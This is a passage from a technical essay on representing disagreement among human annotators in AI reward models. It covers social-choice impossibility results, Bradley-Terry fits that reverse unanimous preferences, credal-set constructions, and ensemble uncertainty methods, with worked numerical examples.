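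A compromise that matches both advisers in one case can still contradict them in another. Setting $p=h=0.4$ gives $ph=0.16$, which matches both advisers here. Suppose, though, that a change spares calm users a hurt but leaves them 0.7 worse off in other ways, while anxious users gain 0.3. Its value is $(1-p)h+0.3p-0.7(1-p)$, which is 0.14 for both advisers and −0.06 for the compromise.

"On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers" (Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, 1989) considers two people who maximise expected utility and differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. It proves that no expected-utility maximiser other than the two themselves respects every strict preference they share, so any compromise that maximises expected utility violates at least one of those preferences. The theorem assumes that the value of an outcome to each person does not depend on which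 state of the world occurs. It also assumes that the two share a strict preference between some outcomes, which rules out exactly opposed tastes.

The reason is fairly short. Anyone who respects all their shared strict preferences must value options by a weighted sum of their two expected utilities, with no negative weights. If all three utility functions give zero to the same outcome, this means that for every state $s$ and outcome $r$

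$$P(s)\,U(r)=\alpha\,P_1(s)\,U_1(r)+\beta\,P_2(s)\,U_2(r).$$

Here $P$ and $U$ are the compromise's probability and utility functions, the numbered functions are the two people's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights. In state $s$, the right side mixes the two utility functions in the ratio $\alpha P_1(s):\beta P_2(s)$. The left side has the same utility function in every state, so this ratio must also be the same in every state. If neither weight is zero, that requires $P_1=P_2$. Since the two people have different probabilities, one of the weights must be zero.

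A sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), lets the value of an outcome vary with the state. Compromises then sometimes exist, but only under "very restrictive" conditions, according to its abstract. A group like the two advisers therefore has to accept one member's view entirely, override some shared preferences, or keep both pairs of probabilities and utilities.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

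Overriding a shared preference may be reasonable. The advisers agree on blunt advice only because their two disagreements cancel out, and at least one adviser is wrong about $p$. If a survey found that 80% of users are anxious, the first adviser would switch to gentle advice. Mongin (2017, written in 1997) calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) argues that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. In its example, two men both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. The paper makes unanimity binding only when everyone has the same probabilities for the events that matter to the choice. This weaker requirement allows the ordinary compromise, in which society's utilities are a weighted combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted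 combination of their probabilities. For the two advisers, equal weights give $p=h=0.5$ and gentle advice. The forecasters would also return to 0.34.

People who accept the objection still disagree about how much agreement to discard. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, start from the idea that beliefs can be wrong but tastes cannot. They count a unanimous preference if some shared belief would lead everyone to the same choice. No such belief exists for the duel if each man needs a better than even chance of winning. But the advisers would both choose blunt advice if they both believed that 20% of users are anxious, so their agreement counts under this test, though not under the 2004 test.

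Even when people assign the same probability, their agreement may be unsound. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), a paper in *Theoretical Economics*, discusses "complementary ignorance", in which people agree only because they have different private information. Suppose some advice is dangerous only to someone who takes two particular drugs. One doctor knows that the patient takes the first drug and thinks there's a 10% chance that he takes the second. Another doctor knows that he takes the second and thinks there's a 10% chance that he takes the first. Both put the risk at 10%, but if they combined what they know, they would be certain that the advice is dangerous for him.

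The conflict remains even when each person holds a set of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even if everyone has the same set, respecting their tastes is incompatible with a dual form of the unanimity principle for incomplete preferences.

Spurious unanimity is a strong reply to the 1989 theorem, but it also weakens the case for sets, because a set preserves mistaken agreements as well as sound ones. A developer can use the reply only by finding out why people agree, and a preference dataset would record that both advisers chose blunt advice, but not $p$ or $h$. The reply also doesn't apply when people differ only in their tastes, and single reward models can break unanimous agreements then too.

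### Fitted rewards that reverse a unanimous choice

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) treat reward learning as a kind of voting. Each response is a list of features, each annotator scores responses by a weighted sum of those features, and the reward model must also be a weighted sum. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit can give the lower reward to a response that every annotator prefers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the result covers a broad class of convex losses. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report an incorrect value in the published proof but say that the result still holds once the value is corrected.

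In a small example, eighty annotators want detail and warmth equally, and twenty want only brevity. All of them compare A with B, B with C, A with C, and D with C.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Score for the 80 | Score for the 20 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 60 | 170 | −110 | 2.139 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 120 | −60 | 1.304 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.217 |
| D | 9 | 12 | 21 | −9 | 0.211 |

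All 100 annotators prefer D to C, but the fitted reward is higher for C. The first three comparisons all split 80–20, so on those alone the best fit puts A as far above B as B is above C. A has 50 more points of detail than B, and B has 50 more than C, so detail alone produces equal gaps and warmth gets no weight. The fourth comparison raises the weight on warmth, but not enough to rank D above C. C and D are so alike that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit, and giving warmth enough weight to correct the ranking would distort the larger gaps between A, B and C.

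Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give a similar explanation in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Disagreement limits how large the fitted rewards can be, and long or frequent comparisons have more influence on the rewards within that limit. They think the result matters most when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

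A more flexible model would fit the table correctly, since it could give each response its own reward, but added flexibility does not solve the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy show that for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, there is a set of responses on which the fit reverses a unanimous preference. For degree 2, eight responses and three voters are enough. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer. For linear rewards, they show that under suitable assumptions the fit respects unanimity if the comparisons are all equally long and point in every direction equally often. Real datasets do not meet this condition, but developers have some control over which comparisons they collect.

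These existence proofs use responses constructed for the purpose, so they don't show how often a real reward model reverses a unanimous choice. Human labels provide a little evidence. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted linear rewards to the *Machine Deliberation* dataset, which records each annotator's labels separately. Their method allows small departures from linearity during fitting, then scores responses using only the linear part. It violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences, counted together, than a linear Bradley-Terry fit. So the standard fit violates some of these preferences in practice, at least for linear rewards on fixed features, which are much simpler than a fine-tuned language model.

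### Majorities that go in a circle

No reward function, however flexible, can match majority preferences that form a cycle like the one described earlier, known as a *Condorcet cycle*. Suppose a third of people rank three summaries, from best to worst, short, medium, long; another third rank them medium, long, short; and the rest rank them long, short, medium. Then two thirds prefer short to medium, two thirds prefer medium to long, and two thirds prefer long to short. Each summary wins half of its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

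In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, without ties, a reward function can rank every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In a simulation with three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produced a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, even with only three annotators.

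That last result is less bad for reward models than it sounds. It assumes that each annotator draws a ranking at random, either with all rankings equally likely or from a *Luce model*. A Luce model fills the places from the top, picking each response with a probability proportional to its weight. The probability that a random person prefers one response to another is then the first weight divided by the sum of the two. This is a Bradley-Terry model, so if the weights differ, majorities in the whole population never form a cycle. The cycles come from asking a small panel about many responses, and for a fixed list of responses a large enough panel would eliminate them. But the cycle among the three thirds who disagree about summaries remains however many people the developer asks.

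### What a set of rewards repairs

Using a separate reward function for each group avoids both failures. In the table, D has a higher reward than C for both the 80 and the 20, which preserves the unanimous preference. In the summary example, three reward functions describe the three groups exactly and show that the groups agree on no pair.

A single reward could also have correctly ranked D above C. Averaging the two groups' scores, weighted by group size, gives 15 for D and 14 for C. The mistake comes from fitting one reward to the pooled comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. Learning it requires information about who gave which label, as does building a set of group rewards from labels. When people differ only in their values, a set therefore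 preserves unanimity no better than a well-made average, but it doesn't require the developer to fix the weights first.

Pooled fitting also depends on weights that the developer may never have chosen, such as how often each response appears in the data. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of user. One type scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward. But if the third response, which neither type likes best, makes up 4% of the alternatives in the data instead of 2%, direct preference optimisation switches from favouring the second response to favouring the first. This happens even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's tastes.

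A set containing the two groups' rewards doesn't specify how much weight each group gets, but someone eventually has to choose between A and B. The set is the same whether the groups have 80 and 20 members or 99 and 1. Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average reward across users, partly because comparisons don't determine where each type's reward scale starts. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change which response has the highest average, but it can change which type counts as worst off, which is why they reject training for the worst-off type. Their argument assumes that one unit of reward means the same for every type, which comparisons can't confirm.

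Deciding whose views to include in the set is harder still. Elkin considers ten equally competent people, nine of whom agree, and suggests that the tenth should perhaps give way. If the set includes all ten, the tenth can widen every interval and veto any agreement, while adding a hundred people who share the majority's view would change nothing. If each annotator independently has a 99% chance of preferring D to C, a panel of 100 is unanimous about 37% of the time and a panel of 1,000 almost never is. A set with one reward function per annotator would therefore produce very little agreement. A developer can get more by admitting only large groups or a few written principles, but that agreement depends on someone's decision about whose objections count.

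## Building a credal set from preference labels

A developer who has decided whose views count still has to turn those people's labels into a set of probabilities. There are several ways to do this, and they give very different sets from the same labels. The table compares four of them on the running example, in which 60 of 100 annotators prefer A (45 of the 50 in one group and 15 of the 50 in the other), and on 10,000 annotators with the same proportions.

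| Construction | 100 annotators | 10,000 annotators | What the width reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise Beta model | 0.588 to 0.608 | 0.5999 to 0.6001 | Influence of the starting opinion |
| Likelihood cut at 15% | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.59 to 0.61 | Too few labels |
| Hull of the two groups | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.90 | Which group the users resemble |
| Majority share as a lower bound | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 | How far the vote is from unanimous |

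A fifth construction, the conformal set, has no row because its width depends on how wrong the model has been on other pairs.

### Counting labels

Suppose a Bayesian wants the probability that the next annotator will prefer A. She starts with a Beta distribution over the unknown share of people who prefer A, which has the same effect as $s$ imaginary earlier labels, a fraction $t$ of them for A. If $k$ of $n$ real labels then favour A, her answer is $(k+st)/(n+s)$. The *imprecise Beta model*, which comes from Walley's work, fixes $s$ but lets $t$ take every value between 0 and 1. The bounds are therefore

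$$\underline{P}=\frac{k}{n+s},\qquad \overline{P}=\frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

With no labels, the interval runs from 0 to 1. With $s=2$, the value used in the table, 6 votes out of 10 give an interval from 0.50 to 0.67.

This interval is much too narrow to be a margin of error. The 95% interval for 60 votes out of 100, about 0.50 to 0.70, is ten times as wide. Each starting opinion leads to a distribution over the unknown share, and the model keeps only the average of that distribution. The width of the model's interval therefore shows how much the starting opinion still matters, not how far the sample may be from the population. To include sampling error, a developer could compute a 95% interval for each starting opinion and keep the lowest and highest endpoints.

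The model also has little data per pair in a typical preference dataset, where many pairs have a single label. With $s=2$, one vote for A gives an interval from 1/3 to 1 on every such pair, regardless of the responses' content. Like a Bradley-Terry fit, the model uses only counts, so it can't distinguish people who waver from groups that disagree.

### Taking the hull of people or groups

If the developer knows who belongs to which group, she can estimate a probability for each group and keep every mixture of these probabilities. In the running example, the mixtures range from 0.3 to 0.9, and more labels would not narrow this range. She can also estimate each group's probability as an interval. The imprecise Beta model gives 0.865 to 0.904 for one group and 0.288 to 0.327 for the other, so the combined set runs from 0.288 to 0.904.

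Treating every annotator as a separate group works badly when each person labels a pair only once. Someone who picked A gets an estimated probability of 1 and someone who picked B gets 0, so a single dissenter widens the credal set to the whole interval from 0 to 1. To avoid this, developers need either repeated labels from each person or a model that estimates each person's taste from their answers to many pairs. They can also take the convex hull of the probabilities predicted by several trained reward models, but the set then represents disagreement among models rather than people.

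### Separating the people from the prompts

Group probabilities also depend on what the groups are asked. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, build a hull that keeps the two apart. They start with a finite list of *environments*, which are distributions over inputs, and a finite list of *labellers*, which give a distribution over labels for each input. Every environment is paired with every labeller, and the credal set is the convex hull of the results:

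$$\mathcal{P}=\mathrm{Conv}\{P_{ij}\},\qquad P_{ij}(x,y)=P_i(x)\,P_j(y\mid x).$$

Here $P_i$ is an environment, $P_j$ is a labeller, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its label. The paper is about classification, with hospitals as environments and medical experts as labellers. For preference data, an environment would be a mix of prompts and response pairs, and a labeller would be an annotator or a group of users.

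Venkatesh and colleagues measure the size of the set by its diameter, the largest distance between two members. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If there is only one environment, the diameter is the largest average distance between two labellers. If each labeller also always gives the same input the same label, the diameter equals the highest disagreement rate between any two labellers, which a developer can measure by having everyone label the same inputs. With ten labellers, about 375 inputs are enough to estimate the diameter to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

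Annotators do waver, though, and the disagreement rate then overstates the distance between them. Two annotators who each prefer A with probability 0.6 disagree 48% of the time, although the distance between them is zero. The two groups in the running example are 0.6 apart, but random members of the two groups disagree 66% of the time. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that the disagreement rate is only an upper bound on the distance when labels are random. But they claim that the rate equals the distance for annotators who make random mistakes about a shared correct answer, which appears to be wrong. Two annotators who are each wrong on a random 10% of inputs have identical label distributions, yet they disagree on 18% of inputs.

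When the environment varies too, the diameter lies between two bounds:

$$\max\{\eta_X,\eta^*\}\ \le\ \mathrm{diam}(\mathcal{P})\ \le\ \eta_X+\min\{\eta^*,(1-\eta_X)\bar\eta\}.$$

The largest distance between two environments is $\eta_X$. The largest average distance between two labellers in any one environment is $\eta^*$, and the largest distance between two labellers on any single input is $\bar\eta$.

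Suppose two groups agree about coding prompts, but on every medical prompt one group prefers the blunter answer with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. If 10% of the annotated prompts are medical, the average distance between the groups is 0.06. If 60% of prompts are medical after release, it is 0.36. The two environments are 0.5 apart, so the bounds on the diameter are 0.5 and 0.8, and its actual value is 0.51. A developer who measured disagreement only on the annotated prompts would conclude that the groups hardly differ.

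The paper calls this the *gating effect*, because the environment controls how much of the disagreement is visible. In its example, two labellers switch from one label to the other at different points on a line, and a bell-shaped distribution of inputs moves along the line. The distance between environments stays at about 0.38, but the distance between the joint distributions rises sharply when the inputs reach the region where the labellers disagree.

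The diameter of the credal set limits the extra loss when a model is trained under one member of the set and used under another. For losses between 0 and 1, the model's expected loss exceeds the best achievable loss in training by at most the diameter plus the usual statistical error. In the worst case, with one environment, no learning method can reduce the extra loss below half the diameter, because wherever two labellers give different labels, a prediction that matches one contradicts the other.

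To train a single model that does as well as possible in the worst case, one solves

$$\min_h\ \max_{i,j}\ L_{ij}(h),$$

where $L_{ij}(h)$ is the expected loss of model $h$ under environment $i$ and labeller $j$. Only extreme points need checking, so the worst case is always one of the listed combinations. A training loop can update the model on whichever combination is currently worst, or use a smoother version that weights every combination and gives more weight to those with higher losses.

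In a preference model, this procedure can let one group determine the prediction because its labels are harder to predict, not because current systems serve it badly. For a single pair under the usual logarithmic loss, if two groups prefer A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the best worst-case prediction is 0.5, since that gives both groups the same loss and any other prediction is worse for one of them. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.55, the best worst-case prediction is 0.55, which is exactly the less decided group's probability. A developer could avoid this by measuring how much each group's loss exceeds the lowest loss possible for that group. The predictions in the two examples would then be 0.62 and 0.74. With either measure, training produces a single probability, so the disagreement between the groups is no longer visible in the finished model.

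The paper's experiments test the bounds and estimators on simulated data. With 20 environments and 10 labellers, all 40,000 pairs of joint distributions satisfied the bounds. When both the environment and the labeller changed, the upper bound exceeded the true distance by an average of 0.165 for labellers who waver and 0.096 for labellers who don't. In another test, labellers who never waver labelled 1,000 inputs drawn from each of 500 environments. The estimated diameter was off by about 0.012 on average, for diameters that averaged 0.465. The error shrank at the expected rate as the samples grew. But taking the highest of many noisy disagreement rates pushes the estimate up. In the noisiest simulation, the highest true rate was 0.50 and the average estimate was 0.52. None of the experiments uses human labels or trains a model with the min-max objective.

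### Keeping every model that fits well enough

A different approach needs no group labels. Its *relative likelihood* compares how probable a model makes the observed labels with how probable the best-fitting model makes them. The credal set contains every model whose relative likelihood is at least some cut-off $\alpha$:

$$C_\alpha=\Big\{h:\frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'}L(h')}\ge\alpha\Big\}.$$

Here $L(h)$ is the likelihood of the labels under model $h$. For a single proportion, a cut-off of 0.15 gives an interval close to an ordinary 95% confidence interval. For example, 6 votes out of 10 give an interval from 0.30 to 0.85. A lower cut-off gives a larger set.

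Adam, Van Camp and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring from an imprecise Plackett–Luce model*, apply the idea to rankings. The Plackett-Luce model is the Luce model described earlier, with its weights renamed strengths. If $\tau(k)$ is the response in place $k$ and $v$ lists the strengths, a ranking of $n$ responses has probability

$$P_v(\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{v_{\tau(k)}}{v_{\tau(k)}+\dots+v_{\tau(n)}}.$$

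*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that the Plackett-Luce model reduces to Bradley-Terry for two options, with each option's strength equal to $e$ raised to its reward. The imprecise version replaces the single strength vector $v$ with a set of vectors and gives the lowest and highest probability of each ranking across that set.

Adam and colleagues work through a case with four items, here called W, X, Y and Z, whose strengths add up to 1. W's strength lies between 0.375 and 0.625, X's is 0.083, Y's lies between 0.033 and 0.2, and Z's lies between 0.125 and 0.375. Of the 24 possible rankings, only four are the most probable for some admissible strengths: WYZX, WZXY, WZYX and ZWYX. All four put W above X and Y, and Z above X. The output can therefore be a partial ranking that leaves the order of Y and Z open.

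Comparing all possible rankings quickly becomes impractical, since ten items can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. A shortcut is to place one item above another whenever its lowest strength exceeds the other's highest. This never removes a ranking that belongs in the answer, but it can leave in some that don't. For example, if W's strength is always slightly higher than Z's but their ranges overlap, the shortcut leaves in rankings that place Z above W.

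In their experiments, Adam and colleagues predicted a ranking for each new case from the rankings of similar cases. Most of the datasets, which included Housing and Wisconsin, were adapted from classification, so the results do not concern human judgements of text. Adam and colleagues approximated the likelihood set with 200 random strength vectors around the best fit and chose the spread by cross-validation. The width of their sets therefore depended on this tuning as well as on the likelihood. They scored partial rankings on how many comparisons the method stated and how many of those were right. Basu, Destercke and Quost take a Bayesian approach to the same model in *A robust Bayesian estimation approach for the imprecise Plackett-Luce model*.

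Likelihood sets handle scarce labels well only if the family of models is right. In the earlier example of two equal groups, the pooled shares were 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 57% for A over C, which no Bradley-Terry model can match. The likelihood set still shrinks around one reward function as labels accumulate, and that function predicts the wrong share for at least one of the three comparisons.

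Neural networks are also a practical problem, because nobody can list all the parameter settings that pass the cut-off. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, avoid the search by adjusting the scores of a single trained classifier. They add a constant to the score for one class on every input and increase it until the likelihood of the training data falls to the fraction $\alpha$ of its original value. Then they start again from zero and decrease the constant until the likelihood falls to the same level. The class's probabilities at these two limits are the ends of its interval. This takes no retraining, so they can apply it to large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text.

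The method would not transfer directly to preference models. Their two classes are "the first response wins" and "the second response wins", so adding a constant to one class adds the same amount to every reward gap. The resulting set would represent uncertainty about whether annotators favour the first response, not about which responses are good. It would also be very narrow. With 10,000 labels and typical predictions, a cut-off of 0.15 allows a shift of about 0.04 in the log-odds, or one percentage point. Multiplying all the reward gaps by a positive constant would treat the two positions alike, but it would not change which response has the higher reward.

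### Calibrating the set on past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out cases to decide how wide its sets should be. Suppose a developer has 19 held-out pairs, each labelled by so many people that she practically knows the true share who prefer A. The 18th smallest of the model's 19 errors is 0.15. For each new pair, she keeps every probability within 0.15 of the model's prediction, so a prediction of 0.6 becomes 0.45 to 0.75. If the new pair comes from the same source as the other 19, the set contains the true share with at least 90% probability. This holds however poor the model is, which is a big advantage over the likelihood set.

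The conformal guarantee is an average over pairs. If 8% of pairs are contested, the sets could miss the true share on every one of them and still meet the 90% target. The guarantee also no longer holds when prompts or users change. Developers seldom know the true shares, either. When 60% of people prefer A, the share among four annotators has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so even a perfect model would appear to make large errors, and noise in the labels would make the sets wide. Conformal sets therefore capture the model's total error about the people who supplied the labels, including error from using the wrong family of models, but not any difference between those people and the eventual users.

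### Training on sets of labels

Most of the constructions so far put a set around an estimate. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, instead give the model a set for each training example. They use the most popular label's share of the annotators' votes as a lower bound on its probability and leave the remaining probability free. If 70% of annotators say a picture shows a cat, the set contains every distribution that gives "cat" at least 70%.

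The method then trains a classifier with two output layers on top of shared features. One layer minimises the highest loss over each example's set, and the other minimises the lowest. The prediction is the set of all mixtures of the two outputs, and the distance between the outputs measures the model's uncertainty. If a single answer is needed, the method uses the midpoint.

On CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with about 50 human labels each, this classifier matched the 87.0% accuracy of an ensemble of five networks. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2.9%, compared with 4.3% for the ensemble. Another baseline, which makes random changes to one network, was better calibrated at 0.9% but less accurate at 85.6%. The method's theory assumes that each credal set contains the true label distribution, but Wang and Chau acknowledge that sets built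 from a finite number of annotations may not contain it.

With two options, the construction favours the majority. A 60–40 vote for A gives the set from 0.6 to 1, which excludes both the second group's 0.3 and an even split. If we trained both layers on this pair alone, the cautious one would settle at 0.6 and the optimistic one near 1. The midpoint would be 0.8, so a model designed to represent disagreement would be more confident in the majority's choice than the annotators were. The lower bound makes more sense for photographs, where the most popular label is usually correct, than for matters of taste.

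Wang and Chau leave large foundation models to future work. The experiments in this section all use image classification, other classification tasks, label ranking or simulated labels, so they do not show how any of these constructions would perform on a reward model for text.

### How intervals spread from one pair to another

Reward models are useful because they can rank responses that nobody compared directly. Small uncertainties about the observed comparisons can become very large ones in the process. Because reward gaps add up under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply:

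$$\frac{P(i\succ j)}{P(j\succ i)}=\frac{P(i\succ k)}{P(k\succ i)}\cdot\frac{P(k\succ j)}{P(j\succ k)}.$$

Suppose $i$ beats $k$ with a probability between 0.9801 and 0.9999, and $k$ beats $j$ with probability 0.02. The odds of $i$ over $k$ lie between about 49 and 9,999, and the odds of $k$ over $j$ are 1 to 49. Their product lies between about 1 and 204, so $i$ beats $j$ with a probability between 0.50 and 0.995. The interval has grown from about two percentage points wide to almost 50. Two percentage points this close to 1 correspond to a reward gap of 5.3, compared with 0.08 near 0.5.

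Ordinary data can produce such intervals. If $k$ is a poor response and all 99 annotators prefer $i$ to it, the imprecise Beta model with $s=2$ gives a probability between 0.98 and 1. The upper bound of 1 allows an infinite reward gap, so $i$ could beat $j$ with any probability from 0.50 to 1. Two good responses can each beat a bad one almost every time, so comparing them directly is much more informative about which is better. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer $i$ to $j$, the same model puts the probability that $i$ beats $j$ between 0.588 and 0.608. Under Bradley-Terry, $i$ must then beat $k$ with a probability between 0.986 and 0.987, so the direct labels also narrow the original interval.

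Keeping one set of reward functions can give a narrower range than keeping a separate interval for each pair. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, another 60 of 100 prefer B to C, and another 60 of 100 prefer C to D. The likelihood interval for each comparison runs from 0.50 to 0.69. If all three probabilities could take their extreme values at once, A would beat D with a probability between about 0.51 and 0.92. But reward functions that are extreme on all three comparisons fit the labels badly, so a single 15% cut on the joint likelihood excludes them and narrows the range to about 0.63 to 0.87.

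Separate intervals have the advantage that they can expose a wrong model. With 10,000 labels for each comparison, the pooled shares of 60%, 60% and 57% from the two-group example give three narrow intervals that no single reward function satisfies. The credal set is therefore empty, and the developer can conclude that Bradley-Terry does not describe this population. The joint likelihood set cannot expose the problem this way, because it always contains the best-fitting model, even when that model fits poorly.

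### What anonymous labels leave open

Constructing a hull requires knowing who gave which label, and many datasets don't record this. Without that information, a 60% share for A is compatible with a hull as narrow as the single value 0.6 or as wide as the interval from 0 to 1.

Knowing how large the groups are gives some information. If a group makes up a share $m$ of annotators and prefers A with probability $p$, everyone else contributes between 0 and $1-m$ of the votes for A. So

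$$\frac{0.6-(1-m)}{m}\ \le\ p\ \le\ \frac{0.6}{m},$$

and $p$ must also lie between 0 and 1. For a group with 80% of the annotators, this gives 0.50 to 0.75. For half of them it gives 0.2 to 1, and a group with 40% or less could have any preference at all. Anonymous labels therefore say least about the minorities that a hull is supposed to protect.

Adding more pairs does not solve the problem if each label comes from a different person. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But B is everyone's second choice in the first population and A is everyone's second choice in the second, so a developer who wants a response that nobody ranks last would need to choose B for the first and A for the second.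 Asking each person to rank all three responses would distinguish the populations, and so would recording which comparisons came from the same person.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related result by Chidambaram and colleagues about direct preference optimisation. When subpopulations have systematically different preferences and the data do not identify who belongs to which, binary labels can mix these preferences in a way that no method can undo without further structure. They therefore argue for collecting ternary or otherwise richer feedback. Letting people say that they cannot rank two responses also provides richer feedback, but it reveals missing preferences rather than opposed ones.

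Saravanan and colleagues prove that if two populations produce the same anonymous labels, any test based on those labels will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many labels it uses. Repeated labels and an option to abstain remove this ambiguity. In the setting they simulate, guaranteeing a 95% chance of correctly classifying the disagreement on a single comparison would take about 36,000 ordinary labels, 9,100 pairs of repeated labels and 570 labels with the option to abstain. The guarantee is very conservative, since the simulation itself succeeded with 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each other kind. But even 64 repeats is far more than the four labels per comparison in MultiPref. A developer would probably have to pool repeats from many comparisons and assume that people waver about equally on all of them.

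## Bayesian ensembles compared with credal sets

Developers who worry that a reward model is unreliable usually train several and compare their scores; they rarely build a credal set. A *Bayesian ensemble* treats these models as samples from one probability distribution over models, and normally averages them. The same models could instead serve as the extreme points of a credal set, with no averaging. Whether either approach reveals anything about a divided group depends first on which labels each model was trained on.

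### Where the spread comes from

*RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four common designs. Each gives a response a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$ for a chosen $\beta$.

The first design freezes a pretrained language model and trains 20 small networks on its internal representation of the prompt and response. All 20 learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights, and a penalty can keep each one near its starting point so they stay different. The reward is the mean of their scores and the uncertainty is the standard deviation. A second design trains eight adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter the language model itself. A third trains one policy by direct preference optimisation, which implies a reward for each response, and then switches off random parts of the policy's final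 representation 20 times to get 20 slightly different rewards.

The fourth design is a *Bayesian last layer*. It has a single linear layer with weights $\theta$, starts from a bell-shaped prior over those weights, and approximates the posterior with another bell curve centred on the best fit:

$$r=\theta^\top z,\qquad u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top.$$

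Here $z$ is the frozen representation of a response, $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are those of the winner and loser in comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. The weight $w_i$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fitted probability that the winner wins. The uncertainty is large for responses that are unlike any the annotators compared.

This uncertainty can be smaller when annotators disagree more. For example, suppose a single feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the prior is weak. If 100 annotators split 60–40, $H$ is about 24 and A's uncertainty is 0.20. If they split 90–10, $H$ is about 9 and the uncertainty is 0.33. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and drops the weights $w_i$. Exchanging a winner and a loser then leaves $H$ unchanged, so the uncertainty would be the same however people had voted.

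Combining separate reward intervals for two responses can also overstate disagreement about which is better. *RewardUQ* calculates the upper probability that A beats B from A's highest reward and B's lowest. Suppose one model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0, while another scores them at 1.4 and 1. Both models give A a probability of 0.60, yet the separate intervals give a range from 0.35 to 0.80. A penalty in the two trained ensembles pulls rewards towards zero, which limits such offsets. A credal set of whole reward functions avoids the problem because the developer computes the probability under each function before taking the lowest and highest.

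### What more labels do to the spread

If every member of an ensemble freely fits the 100 labels from the running example, they all give 0.6 and the ensemble has no spread. Some ensemble methods therefore train each member on a random resample of the labels. The table compares this approach with training one member on each group.

| Training | 100 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Resamples of the pooled labels | 0.60, spread 0.05 | 0.60, spread 0.005 |
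| One member per group | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.90 and 0.30 |

With pooled labels, the spread shrinks towards zero even though the groups still disagree just as much. If the labels are kept separate, each member's estimate becomes more precise, but the estimates stay 0.6 apart.

A standard formula, which *RewardUQ* also uses, divides the variance of a prediction into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathrm{Var}_k(p_k)+\mathbb{E}_k\big[p_k(1-p_k)\big].$$

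Here $p_k$ is member $k$'s probability for A and $\bar p$ is the average. The first part is usually called epistemic uncertainty and the second *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning randomness that no amount of data removes. Both ensembles in the table average to 0.6, so the total is 0.24 either way. The formula splits this total into 0 and 0.24 with plenty of pooled labels, and into 0.09 and 0.15 with one member per group. The amount of "epistemic" uncertainty therefore depends on how a developer sorted the same people's labels. The name is also misleading in the second case, because another million labels would not reduce the 0.09, while asking the next user which group she resembles would.

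*RewardUQ* uses a statistical model (described in an appendix) that assumes one fixed reward function and treats all disagreement as random noise in the labels. This is a consistent way to measure ignorance about a shared reward, but it means that a small spread is not evidence that people agree.

### Putting the disagreement inside one model

A single model can also represent variation by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response. In the model that Fang and colleagues study, this is a bell curve, and the probability of preferring A is

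$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $r$ is a mean, $s$ is a standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Most existing datasets lack the two coarse quality labels per response that fix the model's scale, so the researchers made them by scoring responses with an external reward model or a language model acting as judge, and cutting the scores at two thresholds.

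The fitted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without these extra labels and less correlated with them, so the standard deviation probably carries some information that the mean does not. But its scale now comes from a machine judge's scores, and people do not necessarily disagree about a response whose score is hard to predict.
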